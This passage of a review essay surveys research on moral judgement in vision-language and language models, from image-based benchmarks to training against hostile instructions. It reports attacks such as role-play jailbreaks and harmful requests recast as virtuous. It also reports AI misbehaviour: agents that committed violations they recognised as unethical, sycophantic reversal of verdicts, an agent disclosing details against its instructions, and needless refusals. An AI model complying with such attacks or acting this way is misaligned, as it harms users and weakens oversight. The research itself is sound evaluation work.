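Pictures don't fully explain the low accuracy. When people had relied on the text for both actions in a pair, the models ordered only 56% to 69% of pairs correctly. Their individual ratings were off by an average of 1.2 to 1.6 points, whereas a program that always answered 4 would be off by about 0.9, based on the rounded ratings for the whole dataset. Park and colleagues call the models' ratings broadly usable, which seems generous.

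Comparisons between different kinds of pair give better evidence of a specifically visual weakness. The models were 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate when people had used different sources to judge the two actions. They did about as well as guessing on the hardest pairs, which combined an action that people judged from the image alone with one that needed both image and text.

### Removing the picture

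Park and colleagues then asked the models to explain their ratings, and used another model to decide which source each explanation depended on. An explanation that described the picture at length still counted as text-based if the rating would follow from the text alone. Where people had needed the image, between 54% and 79% of the explanations ignored it or mentioned it only in passing. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate, although it almost never invented visual details. The judging model agreed with human checkers on only 71.5% of a sample, so these percentages are approximate.

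To test whether the explanations matched the models' behaviour, the researchers replaced the picture with a grey rectangle in cases where the explanation seemed to depend on it. The rating moved by at least a point in 31% to 44% of these cases, though the researchers write that replacing the picture "rarely" changed the verdict. When they instead removed the text in cases where the explanation depended on it, the rating moved in 49% to 66%.

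This comparison is biased against the picture, because removing the text also removes the action the model is meant to rate. It is stranger that so many ratings stayed the same with no action to judge. The result does show that models often attribute a verdict to the picture and then give the same verdict without it, but it doesn't show that pictures hardly matter.

### Why pictures can distort judgement and still go unused

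Yang and colleagues report that images change moral decisions, while Park and colleagues report that models underuse images. The results are compatible because the two teams used different baselines. Yang and colleagues compared a model given an image with a model given none, whereas Park and colleagues compared a meaningful image with a grey rectangle, which is still an image.

Suppose a model rates actions one point more severely whenever a picture accompanies the question, whatever the picture shows. It rates an action 4 from a text description alone, and 3 when the description comes with either a photograph of the scene or a grey rectangle. A researcher who compares the ratings with and without the photograph would correctly find that pictures distort the model's judgement. A researcher who replaces the photograph with the rectangle would also be correct in finding that the model ignores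 what pictures show.

The two studies also put the words in different places. Park and colleagues gave the action as ordinary text, so a model could rely on the wording and make little use of the picture. Yang and colleagues put everything in the image, so a model had no separate text to rely on. Llama's flat line could then be another case of underuse, since the numbers it did not use were inside the picture. On this reading, the models in both studies have trouble using the contents of an image, and "visual distraction" is a misleading name for the problem.

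That explanation fits the results on the number of lives better than those on personal benefit. If LLaVA had only missed the benefit, its choices would not have depended on it, but LLaVA became more likely to choose to act when it would gain. Some images may therefore push a model's decisions in a particular direction. Giving a model the dilemma as text beside a picture of the scene would help separate this effect from missed information, but neither team did this.

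### Models that do better with pictures

The strongest evidence that the gap can close comes from *MM-MoralBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark whose current version covers models as recent as GPT-5. It expands 116 short descriptions of moral violations, written by psychologists, into 1,160 scenarios, each shown as an AI-generated picture with a speech bubble. The models had to judge whether the behaviour was wrong, identify the moral foundation it violated and choose which of two remarks to make in the speaker's place.

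Yan and colleagues also replaced the pictures with written descriptions and repeated the test on ten models. The table gives the average accuracy over the three tasks. Guessing would score 0.381.

| Model | Text | Image | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2-8B | 0.681 | 0.476 | −0.205 |
| InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7B | 0.620 | 0.433 | −0.187 |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5-8B | 0.569 | 0.437 | −0.132 |
| Yi-VL-6B | 0.540 | 0.475 | −0.065 |
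| InternVL3-38B | 0.661 | 0.650 | −0.011 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-40B | 0.522 | 0.520 | −0.002 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 0.618 | 0.628 | +0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.670 | 0.699 | +0.029 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.678 | 0.710 | +0.032 |
| GPT-5 | 0.728 | 0.771 | +0.043 |

The small and rather old mPLUG-Owl2 did as well as Gemini-2.5-Pro with text but fell far behind with images, so much of the difference between weak and strong models comes from how well they handle images. The best models scored slightly higher with images than with descriptions. This agrees with two exceptions in the study by Yang and colleagues, where Gemini-2.5-flash stayed sensitive to the number of lives in images and the larger Qwen3-VL model was steadier than the smaller one.

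Yan and colleagues also classed an error as visual if the model answered correctly from the description but not from the picture, and as a failure of moral reasoning if it answered wrongly from both. Larger models in the same family made fewer visual errors but about as many moral ones. Sanctity remained difficult even for GPT-5, which scored 0.636 on it and 0.908 on fairness.

However, the pictures in this benchmark are a limited test of moral perception. To test whether a model can tell right from wrong, Yan and colleagues made an acceptable version of each scene by changing only the words in the speech bubble. In one scene, a boy points at a teammate who has missed a goal, and the bubble either mocks or encourages the teammate. A model could often answer correctly by reading the bubble and paying little attention to the scene. GPT-5's good results show that its moral behaviour carries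 over to words inside a picture, but they are much weaker evidence that it carries over to scenes without words.

This may explain why strong models did well here and badly on MM-SCALE, where GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not clearly outperform models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. MM-SCALE's pictures show circumstances, such as heat or daylight, that the written action leaves out. Larger models seem to recognise what a picture shows more reliably than they use it to revise their judgement of an act. However, the margins of error for the three commercial models are wide. GPT-5.2's range without examples or reasoning is 49% to 62%, so a moderate advantage over the small models could have gone undetected.

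Another benchmark, *MORALISE*, uses real-world images instead of AI-generated scenes. It has 2,481 image-text pairs on 13 moral topics, all checked by people and labelled to show whether the violation is in the image or the text. The 19 models tested were often reasonably good at judging whether something was wrong, but much worse at identifying the moral concern, especially when the evidence was visual. This may be partly due to the answer format, because choosing among 13 topics is harder than choosing between right and wrong.

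Most of the models in these studies are now old. Yang and colleagues included LLaVA-v1.6 and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, but none of the largest commercial models. The newest model in any of the benchmarks is Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026. Results for LLaVA or mPLUG-Owl2 are useful mainly for showing how the gap has changed.

### Verdicts that don't hold

A model may judge a picture correctly and then abandon that judgement when a user disagrees without offering new evidence. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (Rabby, Papon and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens across 13 models and two sets of pictures. The average rate was 34% to 43% for open models and 7% to 16% for proprietary ones, which included GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro. But some of the proprietary models also rarely corrected an initially wrong judgement.

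Rabby and colleagues describe most of the changes as moves from "morally right" to "morally wrong" in the model's judgement of the pictured act. In most of the open models, user pressure tended to turn approval into condemnation, making the models harsher rather than more permissive.

In *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with a wider range of misleading influences, none of which changed the moral facts of the case. The models reversed their verdicts about 40% of the time on average. Influences in the text were generally stronger than those in the image, even when both were of the same kind.

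These studies are only weak evidence that moral training doesn't carry over to images, though they are often cited for that claim. Rabby and colleagues used only pictures, so their results don't show whether the same models would be steadier about a written case, and researchers have found plenty of sycophancy in text-only models. The comparison by Liu and colleagues suggests that the text channel is the weaker point, which fits the evidence from MM-SCALE that models give less weight to pictures than to words.

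### Safety training in text alone

The studies so far compare finished models, whose developers trained them on many kinds of data. A more direct test is to train a model further on text alone and then see how it behaves with images. In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues used text alone to train vision-language models to avoid harmful answers, and found that the models also gave fewer harmful answers to requests that included images.

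Proponents of text training would hope for this result, and the shared weights make it plausible. But refusals could carry over well even if finer moral judgements don't. To refuse a harmful request, the model has to recognise that it belongs to a broad forbidden kind, and the words often make that clear whatever the picture shows. Weighing ten lives against one, or seeing that a stranger's offer of water is kind, depends on particular facts that may appear only in the picture.

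Yang and colleagues offer a little evidence on the other side. They write that Gemini-2.5-flash had a high refusal rate with text and captions, and that the rate collapsed with images. In the largest set of samples, however, it fell from about 1% with text to 0.5% with images, and the researchers had adjusted the safety settings to make refusals less likely. The drop may be real, but we can learn little from rates this low about how the model would treat a request it ought to refuse.

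### Choosing a fix

The study by Yang and colleagues suggests a simple remedy, which is to have the model describe the picture in words before it decides. This needs no moral labels or retraining, and captions brought most models' sensitivity to the number of lives at stake close to its level in text. This method should work best when a picture contains facts that are easy to state, such as numbers or a written notice.

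A description can also leave out morally relevant details. In Zhu and colleagues' study, pictures predicted moral ratings much better than automatic captions did, and Condez and colleagues found that most captioning models avoid or soften morally negative scenes. GPT-5 scored 4 points lower on written descriptions of Yan and colleagues' scenes than on the scenes themselves. On MM-SCALE, asking models to reason before rating did not reliably improve their ordering, and it made them use fewer of the five ratings, so more pairs tied.

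The results on MM-SCALE support training that makes a model's verdict depend on the picture. The most useful examples would pair one action with two scenes in which people judge it differently, so that a model can't succeed from the wording alone. PolicyShiftGuard's developers similarly trained it to give different answers about one picture under two policies. Training on paired scenes would be a kind of moral grounding, since it needs human judgements about pictures, but it would label actions in their settings rather than label whole photographs as MoralCLIP does.

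*MORALISE* gives more support to labels like MoralCLIP's, because naming the moral concern in a picture is what such labels train models to do. Nobody has shown that a model trained this way does better on the benchmark, and any improvement might not extend beyond naming.

To make verdicts more stable, Rabby and colleagues tried two methods that need no training. One tells the model to reason from visible evidence, and the other has it judge the picture again several times without the conversation. Both usually reduced reversals a great deal, although the first made one model less steady on one set of pictures. With the second method, the model can't use a good objection to improve its verdict, because it never sees what the user said.

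Better moral training in text might be enough to correct the moral errors that Yan and colleagues found in both text and images, provided that the model can already recognise what the picture shows. If a model misjudges a written description of a desecrated grave, better image recognition will not correct the error.

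## Whether moral representation makes behaviour safer

A model can judge a picture correctly and still act badly, as did the agents that posted memes they could recognise as harmful. Advocates of moral grounding expect better moral representation to reduce bad behaviour, because a model can't deliberately avoid a wrong that it doesn't detect. The benefit of better detection depends on how often the model avoids the wrongs it already detects.

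Suppose an assistant recognises 70% of harmful situations and acts safely in half of those it recognises, but in none of the others. It then acts safely in 35% of harmful situations. If it recognised 95% of them, this figure would rise to about 48%. If it still recognised only 70% but acted safely in 90% of those, the figure would rise to 63%.

The agents in the clinical-trial experiment, which used only text, seem to have had more trouble avoiding violations than recognising them. When asked, the offending models rated all but 51 of their 298 violations as unethical. If they could have recognised the same violations while working, perfect recognition would have identified only 51 more. Almost all the experiments that directly test the link between moral recognition and behaviour have also used text.

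### A conscience for game-playing agents

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021), an early test, used 25 text adventure games from the 1980s, in which a player reads a description of a scene and types commands to earn points. Students spent six months reading the games' source code and marking every morally significant event. They rated the severity of each harmful act from 1 to 3, with murder rated 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. An agent's immorality score was the total severity of the harm it did to others in one session. Playing for points could teach an agent to do harm, since 17.2% of the actions that earned points in expert solutions were immoral.

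The basic agent learned a value Q for each possible command, based on the points it expected to earn. Hendrycks and colleagues added a separate language model as a conscience. They had trained it on ETHICS, a collection of people's moral judgements about short written scenarios. If the agent considered stealing a lamp, the conscience read "I steal the lamp" and returned an immorality score. When that score exceeded a threshold, the agent used

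Q′ = Q − 10

in place of Q. If stealing the lamp was worth 6 and leaving it was worth 1, the theft's value fell to −4 and the agent left the lamp alone.

The conscience reduced the average immorality score from 3.13 to 1.90, while the share of each game the agent completed barely changed, from 3.68% to 3.64%. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the fall in immorality as 64% in their text, but the figures in their table give 39%. Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games, but two games account for about half of the average improvement.

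They also tried replacing the conscience's judgements with the students' own labels, which were correct by definition. In place of the near-ban on immoral commands, they tried a small deduction from the agent's reward during training. The table gives the immorality score for each combination. Without any conscience, the score was 3.13.

| How the agent used the judgement | Trained conscience | Perfect labels |
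|---|---|---|
| Small deduction from the reward | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| Near-ban on the command | 1.90 | 0.13 |

These results contain the best evidence that moral knowledge improves conduct. The trained conscience was right on only 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions, and replacing it with perfect labels almost eliminated the harm under the near-ban. But when the same labels were used only to deduct from the reward, nearly ten times as much harm remained. The agent's conduct therefore depended both on whether the moral judgement was right and on how much control the designers gave that judgement.

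A content filter works like the near-ban, because the platform removes whatever the filter flags. An assistant or a robot usually has no fixed rule linking a moral judgement to an action, so its training has to determine how much moral considerations weigh against the user's request or the task's goal.

The negligible drop in completed gameplay offers limited reassurance because the agents finished less than 4% of each game on average, so they rarely reached the later puzzles where a player might have to steal or fight to progress. The expert solutions completed every game, with an average immorality score of 14.12.

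In 2023 Pan and colleagues built a larger test, MACHIAVELLI, from 134 choose-your-own-adventure stories. They used language models to label the scenes for power-seeking and for harms such as deception. They found some tension between earning points and behaving ethically. A moral conscience and moral instructions improved the balance but did not remove the tension.

A later study of the same games, *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), made the balance between reward and moral behaviour adjustable. A number α sets how much weight moral classifiers have in the agent's choices, relative to the policy it learned from the game's rewards. At α = 1 the classifiers have full weight. A developer can change α without retraining the agent, but she still has to decide how much reward to give up for fewer moral violations.

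### Training the agent itself

The conscience in these games was separate from the agent, whereas moral grounding, as its advocates usually describe it, changes the model that makes the decisions. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) made this kind of change to text-only language models that played the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

In each round of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing, so a player earns more in each round by defecting, whatever the other does. Tennant and colleagues added moral rewards to the game's points, for example by penalising a model that defected against a partner who had just cooperated. This training made a model unlearn a selfish strategy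 it had previously developed, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games.

However, the games closely resembled one another. *MoralReason* (2025) raises this objection and proposes rewarding a model's moral reasoning as well as its choices, so that training affects how it handles unfamiliar dilemmas.

Cooperation is also a crude measure of morality. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) scores an agent's morality in the prisoner's dilemma by the share of rounds in which it cooperates:

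m = (number of rounds in which it cooperates) / (total number of rounds)

An agent that cooperates for ten rounds with a partner who cheats every time gets a perfect score, although many people would call it gullible. If the two players are companies setting prices, cooperation could be illegal collusion. A better test would be to train a model in the game and measure its behaviour in other settings.

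### Conduct under hostile instructions

Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained three text-only models on the prisoner's dilemma, then gave them written scenarios about topics such as corruption, whistleblowing and the distribution of scarce goods. In one, a poor family needs medicine for a sick child but can't pay, while a wealthy customer waits impatiently. The model had to choose one of four actions, each rated from 0 to 1 for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness. The model's score was the average of the chosen action's five ratings, with lower scores being better.

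Singh then repeated the scenarios with hostile instructions that told the models to put aside their moral commitments, for instance by playing a ruthless character. His main measure, the worsening, was the score under hostile instructions minus the score without them. He also gave the models 200 yes-or-no questions from ETHICS to measure their moral judgement.

The table shows his results for the largest model, Gemma-2-27B, averaged over five training runs. The conduct results are also averaged over 205 scenarios. One of the two moral rewards depended on the model's actions in the game. The other came from a second language model, which rated the quality of the first model's moral reasoning.

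| Reward added in training | Score without hostile instructions | Average worsening | ETHICS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.060 | 0.175 | 78.0% |
| Random, without hostile instructions in training | 0.058 | 0.177 | 78.0% |
| Random, with hostile instructions in training | 0.062 | 0.168 | 78.1% |
| For moral actions, with hostile instructions in training | 0.041 | 0.045 | 67.2% |
| For moral reasoning, with hostile instructions in training | 0.045 | 0.030 | 67.9% |

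The reward for moral reasoning cut the worsening from 0.175 to 0.030. A random reward had almost no effect, even when a quarter of the training episodes included hostile instructions, so practice with such instructions alone doesn't explain the gain. In a separate run without hostile instructions in training, the moral reasoning reward cut the worsening from 0.162 to 0.031 on 30 scenarios, but accuracy on ETHICS fell to 66.5%.

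### Judgement and conduct come apart

Moral training improved the model's choices but lowered its accuracy on ETHICS, which tests whether it can identify wrong acts. Hostile instructions made the untrained model's choices about four times as bad, raising their average score from 0.060 to 0.235, but its average ETHICS accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 77.1%.

These results are strong evidence against using a moral judgement test instead of measuring behaviour. A developer who looked only at ETHICS scores would have rejected the training that made the model behave better and missed nearly all the damage from the hostile instructions.

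Singh's results don't show that the trained model had lost moral knowledge. He confirmed that accuracy fell because the model's answers changed, not because a program failed to read them, but he does not report whether the model had become stricter or more lenient. The correct answers in ETHICS record people's judgements, so a model that applied a stricter standard could score lower without having lost moral knowledge. Under hostile instructions, the trained model's accuracy rose from 67.9% to about 70%. A probe on its activations could help show whether the information was still there, but Singh did not train one for moral content.

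Better conduct doesn't always come with a loss of accuracy. On a smaller model, Gemma-2-9B, the reward for moral reasoning reduced the worsening in conduct from 0.180 to 0.061, and accuracy rose slightly, from 81.0% to 83.5%. Llama-3.1-8B kept the same accuracy, and its small improvement in conduct could be due to chance.

Even the 27-billion-parameter model could improve without losing accuracy. Singh calculated the average difference between the trained and untrained models' activations under hostile instructions, then steered the untrained model by adding that difference to its activations. At one strength, this cut the worsening from 0.173 to 0.107 and left ETHICS accuracy at 78.0%. Doubling the strength cut the worsening to 0.054 but lowered accuracy to 74.5%. The added difference represents whatever the training changed, and need not correspond to a moral concept such as care.

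At sixteen times the first strength, the model no longer gave a readable answer to any scenario, so the worsening reached zero. On a measure of bad behaviour alone, this would be a complete success. Singh's scenarios also gave the models no option to refuse, so his results can't show whether moral training causes needless refusals.

### What the moral reward taught

The random rewards show only that the reward needed some structure, not that it needed moral content. The language model that rated the reasoning also scored its quality and whether the chosen action followed from it, so a reward for careful reasoning about engineering might also have made the trained model harder to manipulate. Singh did not test this, and he acknowledges that the trained model may partly have learned the rating model's habits.

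The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and nobody checked its ratings against people's moral judgements. The trained model could have learned to get high ratings by writing long explanations or naming ethical theories. Its better choices in the scenarios suggest that it learned more than that, but the ratings of those choices came from a single research group, which did not measure how much its raters agreed.

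The reward for moral actions reduced the worsening by about three quarters, even though it applied in only 10 of 3,040 recorded attempts during training. There was little to correct, because the untrained model already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds. Singh suggests that rare rewards can push a model in a useful direction without any visible change during training. That may be right, but he did not test an equally rare reward without moral content, so the explanation needs independent replication. The paper is a single-author preprint.

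Role-play as a named fictional character still worked against the trained models. In the largest one, it raised the score from 0.045 to 0.167 and accounted for about four fifths of the remaining average worsening. Moral training gave Gemma-2-9B no protection against it. An assistant that resists a direct order to ignore its values but gives way when a user asks it to play a villain isn't safe enough to control a robot.

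The model also only had to choose among four written options in each scenario. It didn't have to carry out a plan, handle real files or notice an ethical problem that nobody had pointed out. Singh's results are closer to conduct than an ETHICS score is, but not as close as results from the clinical-trial task, in which the agent edited records.

### One model under different instructions

If moral knowledge controlled behaviour, a model's resistance to harmful requests should stay fairly stable as long as its knowledge doesn't change. In *ProMoral-Bench*, Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026) tested this indirectly by comparing ten ways of prompting four models, using only text. Prompts don't change a model's trained weights, so any moral knowledge stored in them was the same in every condition.

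The researchers measured moral judgement with ETHICS and other tests. They also gave the models disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that looked suspicious. The table shows five of the ten results for GPT-4.1. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that the model complied with.

| Prompting method | ETHICS accuracy | Attack success | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a plan, then solve | 96.0% | 60.0% | 1.0% |
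| Basic instructions only | 94.6% | 48.7% | 3.0% |
| Assigned role | 93.5% | 30.0% | 3.3% |
| Reason from stated values | 89.3% | 31.0% | 4.0% |
| Explore hypothetical cases first | 90.0% | 15.6% | 4.4% |

The prompt that produced the most accurate moral judgements also had one of the highest rates of harmful compliance, while exploring hypothetical cases led to less accurate judgements but much safer conduct. But less accurate judgement didn't make the model safer in general. When the model criticised and corrected its own answers, it scored only 89.9% on ETHICS and still complied with 60.0% of the harmful requests.

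Thomas and colleagues adapted the wording of each method to the task, which complicates the comparison. For the harmful requests, exploring hypothetical cases meant considering whether a request was safe to fulfil, but planning included no comparable reminder. Some of the difference must come from that reminder. Even so, attack success ranged from 16% to 60% with the same stored knowledge.

Thomas and colleagues also varied the content of two prompts for GPT-4.1. The first was an instruction to reason from the value of conformity. Replacing conformity with hedonism, a nearly opposite value, changed attack success only from 0.310 to 0.300 and left needless refusals at 0.040. The second gave the model the role of a safety-conscious assistant. Replacing this role with a typical reasonable adult raised attack success from 0.300 to 0.400.

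Stating the model's job directly seems to affect its conduct more than naming an abstract value, though the difference could partly be chance. The reported rates suggest that each condition used only about 100 to 120 harmful requests, so changing the value made a difference of one request and changing the role a difference of about twelve. The model also refused needlessly more often with the safety role (0.033) than without it (0.008).

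Safety instructions don't always help, either. Singh placed a directive to prevent harm, act honestly and reject unethical roles before his hostile instructions. For the untrained 27-billion-parameter model, this lowered the score under fictional role-play from 0.265 to 0.252, but raised it from 0.201 to 0.270 under a direct instruction to ignore ethics. A safety prompt that works against one type of attack may therefore fail against another.

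### Moral tests and general ability

Language models have become much better at moral judgement tests, but part of that improvement comes from greater general capability. In 2024 Ren and colleagues combined models' scores on a range of general tests into a single measure of capability, then compared it with the models' scores on various safety tests. Scores on ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, correlated strongly with capability.

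To decide whether a short story in the ETHICS test describes something wrong, a model has to follow the story, notice any exception and predict what most people would think. A model that reads better will usually score higher, even if its developers have done nothing to change its conduct. A higher score is therefore not enough evidence that moral training worked. Researchers would have to compare the model with an equally capable one that had no moral training.

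Moral knowledge could still be useful despite the correlation. More capable models might behave better in some situations because they understand the consequences of their actions. But the same understanding could help a model find a more effective way to break a rule.

A model's priorities may predict its conduct better than its moral knowledge does. Two models could both label deceiving a patient as wrong, while one gives more weight to honesty and the other to the patient's comfort. In 2025 Chiu and colleagues studied such priorities with a method called LitmusValues. They gave models written dilemmas in which an AI system had to choose between actions that served different values, and ranked each model's values by its choices.

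The models' value rankings predicted risky choices in the dilemmas, which is partly expected because the rankings came from the same dilemmas. They also predicted harmful behaviour on HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests, which is more impressive. Even a value that sounds harmless, such as care, helped predict risk. These are correlations across models, so they don't show that changing a model's priorities would change its behaviour.

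Labels like MoralCLIP's can teach a model that a photograph involves care and loyalty, but not which should take priority when an agent has to choose between them, or whether either should outweigh the agent's goal. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* gives advocates a partial answer, because it linked human-like representations to safer learning. On that view, such representations make the right priorities easier to learn, but developers still have to teach them.

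### Turning moral representation round

Better moral representation could make some kinds of misuse easier. Robert West and Roland Aydin describe an "AI alignment paradox", in which aligning a model more closely with human values may make it easier for an adversary to misalign it. A model that clearly separates good from bad gives an adversary a clear distinction to reverse.

If an image search engine's embeddings group pictures of humiliation together, a moderator could use the search to find and remove them, but somebody who wants to torment a classmate could use it to collect them. Plain CLIP, whose moral structure is less orderly, would be less useful to both.

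The same is true of training methods. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes how researchers used one procedure to turn GPT-4o into either a selfish agent or a morally motivated one. They calculated the best choices for each type of agent in a prisoner's dilemma and trained the model on those choices. The moral agent followed an economic theory in which a person cares partly about their own gain and partly about what would happen if everyone acted the same way. In a simplified form,

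utility = (1 − κ) × (own points) + κ × (points if both players acted this way)

where κ is the weight on the moral part. With the points given earlier and a partner who is expected to cooperate, defecting is worth 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ, and cooperating is worth 3. The agent cooperates when κ is above 0.5. Setting κ to 0 gives the selfish agent, so whoever controls the training can produce either one.

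*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* also tests whether steering in the opposite direction can undo an agent's ethical training. Such a reversal requires access to the system, and someone with that much access could usually train a harmful model anyway. The paradox is more worrying when an outsider can exploit a model's moral sense through ordinary requests. *Moral Combat* (Khorramrouz, Wang and Levy, 2026) found that harmful written requests recast as virtuous often got past five models' refusals, but it did not test whether models with clearer moral representations were more vulnerable.

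Singh's results count somewhat against the strongest version of the paradox, because his moral training made the largest model harder to turn against its values. The most effective remaining attack, role-play as a named character, raised its score only to 0.167, compared with 0.280 for the untrained model. The paradox is a good reason to test morally trained models against manipulation, but nobody has shown that clearer moral representation makes models less safe overall.

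### The missing evidence from images

No published study appears to have trained a vision-language model on moral data and then measured whether it behaves more safely. Condez and colleagues measured how MoralCLIP arranges pictures and captions, but not the behaviour of any system built on it. Rabby and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tested whether vision-language models keep to their moral verdicts, but did not train the models on moral data or give them tasks to carry out. Yang and colleagues present their results as a warning about robots and self-driving cars, but they too recorded only answers to dilemmas.

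Several experiments come close to testing whether moral representation makes behaviour safer. Han and colleagues trained LLaVA on actions and the settings in which they occur, and it then recognised more of the wrong actions, but the study measured only its judgements. Jindal and colleagues measured conduct. They trained a robotics model on pictures, and it pointed to forbidden objects less often, but the rules concerned weight and heat. Chakraborty and colleagues trained on text alone and reduced harmful answers to requests that included images, which supports safety training without moral labels on pictures.

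Safe-CLIP is the most direct evidence that changing an image encoder can make a vision-language model's outputs safer, but it worked by obscuring what unsafe pictures show. MoralCLIP might avoid that drawback by keeping such pictures distinct from harmless ones. Even then, a model that describes a beating accurately could help a user mock the victim.

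## What a convincing test would look like

A vision-language model that refuses to help a user mock a stranger may have detected that the joke would humiliate someone, or it may have learned to refuse any request containing the word "mock". The refusal looks the same either way, but a model that relies on the word would probably help a user who asked for "a funny caption" instead.

Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, address this problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, their main distinction is between moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate output, and moral competence, which means producing it because of morally relevant considerations. They argue that proof of competence would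 probably be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. Their paper concerns language models, but the distinction matters at least as much for pictures, where a model can also react to superficial cues such as blood or bare skin.

### Why moral competence is hard to test

Haas and colleagues describe three difficulties, which they call the facsimile problem, moral multidimensionality and pluralism. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the facsimile problem is that researchers can't easily tell whether a model is reasoning about a case or reproducing patterns from its training data. Models have already trained on the well-known moral test questions and experts' comments about them, so Haas and colleagues want adversarial questions that are new to the model and expose it if it only guesses what the questioner wants to hear. In one of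 their examples, which involves artificial insemination, a father is also his child's half-brother, presumably because his own father donated the sperm. A model that matches patterns might condemn this as incest.

Small changes in how a question is posed can also change a model's answer. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to write a brief reply or choose from a list. A fair test would therefore repeat each scenario in several wordings and formats.

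Moral multidimensionality means that a verdict depends on many features of a case. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but it may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. The proposed tests vary details like these. A competent model should change its verdict because of the party but not because of the day, so the tests can confirm competence as well as expose its absence.

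Moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life, a difficulty known as pluralism. Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test can solve this, and suggest it may take a global initiative to write evaluations for particular cultures.

### Stable verdicts and stable reasons

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, ran text-only tests of this kind on nine models acting as agents in three simulated jobs. In one job, an agent detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for a legal review before intervening. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of stakes, and ran each combination 100 times.

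For eight of the nine models, paraphrasing alone changed how often the model took a particular action by more than 50 percentage points at some level of stakes. The largest change was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are each model's largest changes across 15 combinations of scenario and stakes, so the typical change was smaller, but with 100 runs per wording, they are far too large to be due to chance.

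A model can also be too steady. In another scenario, a customer asks a financial company's agent about its data policies, and the agent's instructions are to link to the policy rather than explain it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained it almost every time. When Libert and colleagues added facts that made one option clearly right, the model chose that option in only about 72% of runs. It sometimes still gave the details even after the customer had asked to read the policy online and the legal team had said the internal documents contained errors.

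In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion than Kilov's earlier study of tidy and untidy scenarios. They had eight models list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short written cases, then repeated the task with irrelevant details, emotional stories or unrelated chat histories added. The number of features often changed, but their content stayed similar, as measured by embedding similarity. That measure may be too lenient, because two lists about the same story will mention the same people and events even if they differ on what is wrong. The findings are also compatible with those of Libert and colleagues, since a model could list the same considerations every time but weigh them differently.

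### Scoring the reasoning

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, scored how models reason about a dilemma instead of what they decide. They recruited 53 people with degrees or professional experience in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 written dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight, from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for an essential point. Suppose a dilemma had only three criteria, weighted 3, 2 and −3. A response that made the essential point and avoided the fault but missed the lesser point would earn 6 of the 8 available points, or 75 out of 100.

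The researchers applied the criteria to the reasoning that 14 models wrote before answering. One of the 14, GPT-oss-120b, was also the judge. The table shows the average share of criteria that the models satisfied.

| What the criteria cover | Share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful advice | 81.1% |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% |
| Identifying relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Helping the person to act | 50.1% |
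| Weighing considerations against each other | 47.9% |

The paper's text gives lower averages, which don't match its results for individual models. On either set of figures, the models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at weighing considerations. But a model can earn part of the harmlessness score by writing nothing, because an empty response contains none of the faults.

The other scores are hard to interpret without a human comparison. The researchers had experts write high-quality reasoning for 30 of the dilemmas, and it averaged only 0.53 out of 1. Reasoning by other experts who defended the opposite conclusion averaged 0.55, so the criteria don't seem to favour one answer. If good human reasoning scores this low, a model's missing points don't necessarily indicate incompetence.

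Scores on *MoReBench* barely correlated with scores on tests of maths, coding or general reasoning. This is an advantage over ETHICS, whose scores largely follow general capability. However, smaller models often outscored larger ones from the same developer, perhaps because the smaller models write out more of their reasoning and so meet more criteria. The quality of a model's reasoning also correlated only weakly with the quality of its final answer (0.21, which could be chance).

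*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that the benchmark underestimates models. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write the criteria themselves, as the experts had. On 100 of the dilemmas, criteria by three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the experts' points, while the same models' ordinary answers scored 68.2 to 71.9. They also used GPT-5.4 to rewrite the 44% of the experts' criteria that were too specific by the benchmark's own standard. This raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

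The rewriting may have made the test too easy, since Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, then scored 89.0, compared with 90.2 for Claude Opus 4.6. An early 7-billion-parameter Mistral model also covered more of the experts' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Small models may know a lot about morality, as Zhu and Lazar believe, but a long list of standard considerations might cover most of the points in almost any dilemma. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons.

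### A proposed experiment

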